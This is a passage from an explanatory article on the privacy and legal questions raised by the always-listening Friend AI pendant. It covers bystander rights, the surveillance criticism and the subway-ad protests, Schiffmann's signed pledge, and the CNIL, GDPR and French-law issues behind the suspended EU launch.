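The Meta allegations are considerably worse than anything reported about Friend. The glasses have a camera, and according to the complaint, human reviewers watched the footage. Nobody has reported that people at Friend or its model providers review what the pendants pick up. A win for bystanders in the Meta case would therefore not settle whether Friend's automated processing is lawful.

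Friend's terms would protect the company less against Dana than against its own customers, because the arbitration clause ordinarily wouldn't bind a bystander who never accepted it. The company also can't use its agreement with a wearer to cancel Dana's right to sue. But Dana would have difficulty finding out that there was anything to sue over, and then proving what the pendant had picked up, since even its wearer has no log.

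## The surveillance charge and the European inquiry

A lawsuit could compensate Dana for one conversation, but neither damages nor better encryption would resolve the objection many of Friend's critics raise. They object that if the company succeeds, people will get used to a stranger's microphone at the next table, and a start-up will handle much of what they say there, even if it never sells a transcript or trains a model on one. New Yorkers wrote versions of this objection on Friend's posters in autumn 2025.

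Friend placed 11,000 advertisements in subway cars and 1,000 on platforms, according to *Wearable AI that's always listening* (2025), a newsletter from Project Liberty, a group that wants people to have more control over technology. Belanger (2025), in *Vandals deface ads for AI necklaces that listen to all your conversations*, reviewed an online archive of defaced advertisements and found that much of the criticism was about spying. One person called the product "AI surveillance slop". Others attacked data centres or defended human friendship. The graffiti doesn't show how common these views were, since people who liked or ignored the posters didn't write on them.

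### Does "surveillance capitalism" fit?

The Daily Dot and Roytburg both report that the graffiti included the words "surveillance capitalism." Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard Business School professor, made the term famous with a 2019 book about companies like Google. She used it for a business model in which a company records what people do and keeps more data than it needs to run its service. The company uses the surplus to predict what people will do next, and sells those predictions to its customers, which are other businesses, mainly advertisers, rather than the people it watches.

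Some critics, according to The Daily Dot, accuse Friend of existing to steal and sell data, but on present evidence they are wrong. Schiffmann says he has no plans to sell users' data, and there is no evidence that he does. Friend's customers are the people who wear the pendant, who pay for the device and, if they choose, for a memory subscription. A company funded by advertising earns more when people use its product more, but Friend pays its model provider for every exchange, so heavier use costs it money.

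The beginning of Zuboff's model fits the pendant better than the end does. The pendant picks up the speech of people like Dana, who get no service in return, and the company's terms would allow it to train AI on what it collects.

Friend's finances are also a reason to watch what it does next. A subscriber pays about $240 over two years, nearly the price of another pendant, and that could cover the cost of the replies. An owner who doesn't subscribe pays only once, while the company keeps paying for the replies. If too few people subscribe, Friend will need another source of income, and readable conversations are one of the few things it has that another company might buy.

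Project Liberty uses the phrase "intimacy economy", borrowed from Tech Justice Law Project director Meetali Jain, for chatbots that use a humanlike manner, flattery and a long memory to create the illusion of a close relationship. Its own argument about Friend, which applies even if nobody sells the data, is that the companion seems more understanding as the pendant picks up more, and that people who feel understood then let it hear more.

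A memory subscription fits this account well, because the companion becomes harder to give up as it learns more. But the first pendant often worked so poorly that it interrupted this cycle, and Roytburg stuffed hers in her bag after her breakup. Some wearers do become attached, and Schiffmann told Duffy about one who said he would wear his pendant for the rest of his life.

### If pendants became ordinary

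Christopher Register, writing on an Oxford ethics blog while the pendant was still on pre-order, describes two ways to think about its effect on privacy. One treats it as an extension of the wearer's ears and memory. People often talk within earshot of others because they can reasonably expect nobody to pay attention, as when the diners at the next table are busy with their own conversation. A device that listens to and remembers everything removes that protection, even if nobody misuses what it stores.

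The more pendants there are, the harder it would be for people talking in public to show the reasonable expectation of privacy that American wiretap law requires, so bystanders could lose protection without any legislature changing the law.

Register's alternative is to treat the pendant as another individual in the room. Someone who confides in a friend wearing one may then wonder what the pendant "thinks" and what it will tell the friend later. Register doubts that today's AI thinks or judges, but points out that people may hold back if it seems to.

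Schiffmann cannot easily dismiss this as fanciful. He told Duffy that he believes AI companions are "digital beings", and the company's website described the pendant as "always listening and forming their own internal thoughts". He also reassures people that what the pendant hears is for an AI, not a human. That is reassuring only if the AI is a mere machine, because a being with thoughts about what it hears would be someone who had overheard Dana.

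Register suggests that wearers treat the pendant like a person and not bring it to a gathering unless it is invited. This would have given Dana a say before lunch, but it would not help strangers at the next table, since people in a restaurant don't get to approve the other guests.

Project Liberty also gives the best argument for worrying less, which is that people have got used to things that once alarmed them, including Kodak's cheap camera after 1888, online dating, and hosting strangers through Airbnb. The camera is the only close comparison, because people choose whether to date online or rent out a room. But the alarm over cameras also helped inspire Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis's 1890 article *The Right to Privacy*, from which much of American privacy law grew. Project Liberty's own reply is that people have accepted being monitored by their own devices, but have not accepted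 a right to monitor others.

Schiffmann also expects the pendant to become normal. He told Duffy that the "prejudice" against AI companions would fade because they are so convenient, and Belanger reports that he expects the advertising to help. He and his critics therefore mostly agree that the posters were meant to make the pendant seem normal.

### The protest and the pledge

Schiffmann welcomed the graffiti. He told Roytburg that it felt "artistically validating" and that the audience "completes the work". Futurism quotes him as saying that he bought posters with a lot of white space so that New Yorkers would "socially comment on the topic". When Duffy asked what he had learned from the backlash, he mentioned, among other things, that people worried about how much water data centres use. In these remarks, he makes the surveillance charge part of the campaign without answering it.

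Schiffmann listened to his critics at the Washington Square Park protest in October 2025, which was organised by a coalition opposed to overdependence on digital technology. He posted a picture of a flyer for it that told people to "bring your markers", but told The Verge's Hayden Field, in *The Friend AI pendant's creator publicized a 'Friend protest' in NYC*, that he had no part in planning it. The organisers said they had invited him. He flew in overnight from San Francisco and, they said, brought a film crew. The crowd tore up a paper cutout of the pendant, chanting "get real friends". That evening, by his account, he sat in a circle with the protesters for about an hour, and they got him to sign a document they had written.

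He described it to Duffy as a promise never to sell Friend to big technology companies "for their surveillance purposes". The document in the photograph he posted seems narrower. According to Field, it was a handwritten statement that he "will not sell friend.com" to the heads of big technology companies for "surveillance purposes".

Read literally, the promise covers only a web address. Even if it covers the whole company, it forbids a sale only for a purpose that no buyer would admit to. It also doesn't cover licensing the data or selling to a buyer outside Big Tech. Schiffmann signed it, but his investors did not. American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return or relied on it to their detriment, and the protesters would struggle to show either.

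The pledge could still embarrass Schiffmann, since he publicised it himself. It already fits poorly with his remark to Duffy that OpenAI should have gone to him instead of the designer Jony Ive.

A promise to customers in the privacy policy would be worth more. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, sued Toysmart, a failed online toy shop that was trying to sell its customer list after promising never to share it. The list was eventually destroyed. Schiffmann could make the same kind of promise about conversations, and he would give up nothing by doing so if he means what he signed in the park.

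Fabrice Epelboin, a Paris-based expert on the digital world, dismissed the attacks on the posters as "a widespread neo-Luddite reaction" and told AFP that it was easier to go after a poster in the metro than a data centre in a distant suburb. His description fits the graffiti that used Friend as a stand-in for the whole AI industry, but it fits poorly with the graffiti about listening, which objected to a microphone that the poster advertised. Schiffmann thinks the hostility is marginal, which is difficult to reconcile with Epelboin's view that it is widespread.

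### From the Paris metro to a suspension

In October 2025 Schiffmann told Roytburg that he was not selling in Europe because he wanted to avoid the regulatory hassle. A few months later Friend posters covered many Paris metro stations, and by February 2026 the company was offering the pendant in the European Union for €113.

Jérémie Iordanoff, a Green member of the French parliament, called for an investigation by the CNIL, France's data protection authority. He told AFP there was "a strong suspicion" that Friend was not meeting its privacy obligations. The CNIL said the pendant raised questions about how the company uses and secures data, where it stores that data and whether it could reuse it to train AI. The CNIL planned to contact the company about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data.

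Schiffmann answered that Friend was "a lot more secure than the other chatbots" and that its memories were encrypted. This addresses the CNIL's question about security and perhaps part of its question about storage, but not its questions about use and training. He declined to discuss his dealings with the French authorities.

By early April Schiffmann had suspended the European launch. In a statement quoted by the French website Aruco (2026), he said the company wanted to be sure it fully complied with the GDPR before sending the pendant to the EU, and that the success of the Paris campaign had made this more urgent. His wording implies that no pendants had gone to European buyers, although the company had been taking their money or at least offering to.

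It is less clear whether the CNIL opened a formal inquiry. Aruco writes that the CNIL took up the case on its own initiative in February, citing a risk of mass collection of possibly sensitive data. AFP reported only that the CNIL planned to contact the company. Both can be true, because a regulator can look into a product and write to its maker without starting formal proceedings. As of early December 2026, there was no known CNIL inspection, formal notice or fine against Friend, though the CNIL doesn't announce every inspection.

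In 2017 the CNIL publicly warned the maker of My Friend Cayla, a talking doll that sent the company what children said. Bitdefender, a security firm, notes that the doll's Bluetooth connection was insecure and that Germany had already banned the doll. Friend has faced no comparable formal action. The OECD's *AI-Powered Necklace Launch Suspended in EU Over Privacy Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the launch as a "hazard" because the company halted it before any violation had occurred.

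### What the GDPR would require

The GDPR applies to foreign companies that offer goods to people in the EU, so it applied to Friend once the company priced the pendant in euros. The law protects anyone whose data a company handles, including people who aren't its customers. If Dana had lunch in Paris, the remark about a job interview would be Dana's personal data as long as someone could tell whom it was about.

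Most of the duties fall on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data. Friend decides that the microphone stays on, where the sound goes and what becomes a memory, while the wearer decides where to take the pendant. The GDPR exempts people acting for purely personal or household reasons, which might cover a wearer at home. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2014 that a Czech homeowner's security camera fell outside that exemption because it also filmed the street. A wearer in a café could therefore share responsibility for picking up Dana's words, while Friend would answer for what happened to them afterwards. Friend's terms require wearers to obey recording laws, but they can't shift the company's duties onto wearers.

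A controller needs a legal basis for using each person's data. For the wearer, Friend could rely on consent or on the contract. Dana has given no consent and signed no contract, which leaves "legitimate interests". To use that, Friend would have to show that it needs Dana's words for a legitimate purpose and that Dana's rights don't outweigh it. It could argue that it discards the sound quickly and that wishing the wearer's friend luck harms nobody. That would be a reasonable argument for talk about job interviews, but the GDPR has stricter rules for data about people's health, religion and sex lives, and legitimate interests are not enough for those. Friend can't know in advance which kind of conversation an always-on microphone will pick up.

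Controllers must also tell people they are collecting their data. In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about body cameras worn by Stockholm ticket inspectors, that people must get this information when the camera records them. A short notice can be enough if the details are available elsewhere. Friend could print a warning on the pendant, but it would have to be legible from across a table, which would make the pendant look much less like jewellery.

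The data minimisation rule bears directly on Schiffmann's case for constant listening. It allows a company to collect only what it needs for its purpose and requires default settings to reflect that. If the purpose is a companion that knows about the wearer's life without being told, Friend can say that it needs to collect everything it hears. A regulator could reply that the purpose is companionship, which Friend's web chatbot provides without a wearable microphone. The reviewers' experience would support the regulator's argument, because the pendant's useful remarks mostly drew on things that wearers had told it.

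People can normally ask a company for a copy of their data or tell it to delete the data. But if encryption really prevents Friend from reading the memories, the company can't find the ones about Dana. The GDPR makes some allowance for companies that can't identify a person in their data, so this might be lawful, but Dana would have to ask the wearer instead.

### Private speech under French criminal law

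French criminal law is stricter than New York's one-party consent rule. Article 226-1 of the Penal Code punishes anyone who deliberately invades another person's privacy by capturing, recording or transmitting, without the speaker's consent, words spoken privately or in confidence. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a €45,000 fine. Schiffmann's point that the pendant is technically not recording would be little help, since the article also covers capturing and transmitting.

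If the wearer captures Dana's words openly, and Dana knows and could object but doesn't, the article presumes that Dana consented. A wearer who mentions the pendant at the start of lunch is in a much better position than one who hopes Dana will mistake it for a necklace. Prosecutors would also have to prove intent, which would be difficult if the microphone had only picked up a stranger's passing remark.

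On 29 June 2026, the CNIL warned about similar devices, glasses with cameras and microphones. CNIL's *Smart glasses* (2026) describes a risk that constant surveillance becomes trivial, and that people who can never be sure whether someone is recording them begin to censor themselves. The regulator's concern is close to Register's. In the CNIL's online survey of 2,128 adults that January, 67% said smart glasses put privacy at risk.

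The CNIL accepts that such glasses can help disabled people, and it has not called for a ban. It tells wearers to inform people nearby, get consent where appropriate, and turn off the glasses' functions as soon as they are no longer useful. That last step would be hard to follow with a Friend pendant, which is sold on the idea that listening could prove useful at any time. The CNIL also considers indicator lights insufficient because they are visible only at short range. But the warning is about glasses, which can also film people, and it does not mention Friend.

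### Leaving Europe

A month later Schiffmann told Boone Ashworth of WIRED, in an interview that Fast Feed reproduces, that he would "likely" pull the product from the EU because complying with the GDPR made it too expensive to sell there. At the time he hoped to sell 50,000 of the new pendants, ten times the first run.

No regulator or court is known to have found the pendant illegal, and his explanation is plausible. His small company would have to pay for legal advice, a representative in the EU and a written risk assessment. Because it has no European office, it would also have to deal with each country's regulator separately, instead of mainly with one. But money would not solve the whole problem, because lawyers can't make Dana read a privacy notice before speaking. Meta sells its glasses in France, but their camera normally records when the wearer tells it to, and Friend would probably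 have an easier time there with a press-to-talk pendant.

By early December 2026, the company was not known to have announced a return to the EU or confirmed that its withdrawal was final. The withdrawal would not keep every pendant out, since someone could buy one in New York and take it to Paris. They would still have to obey French law on private conversations when wearing it there.
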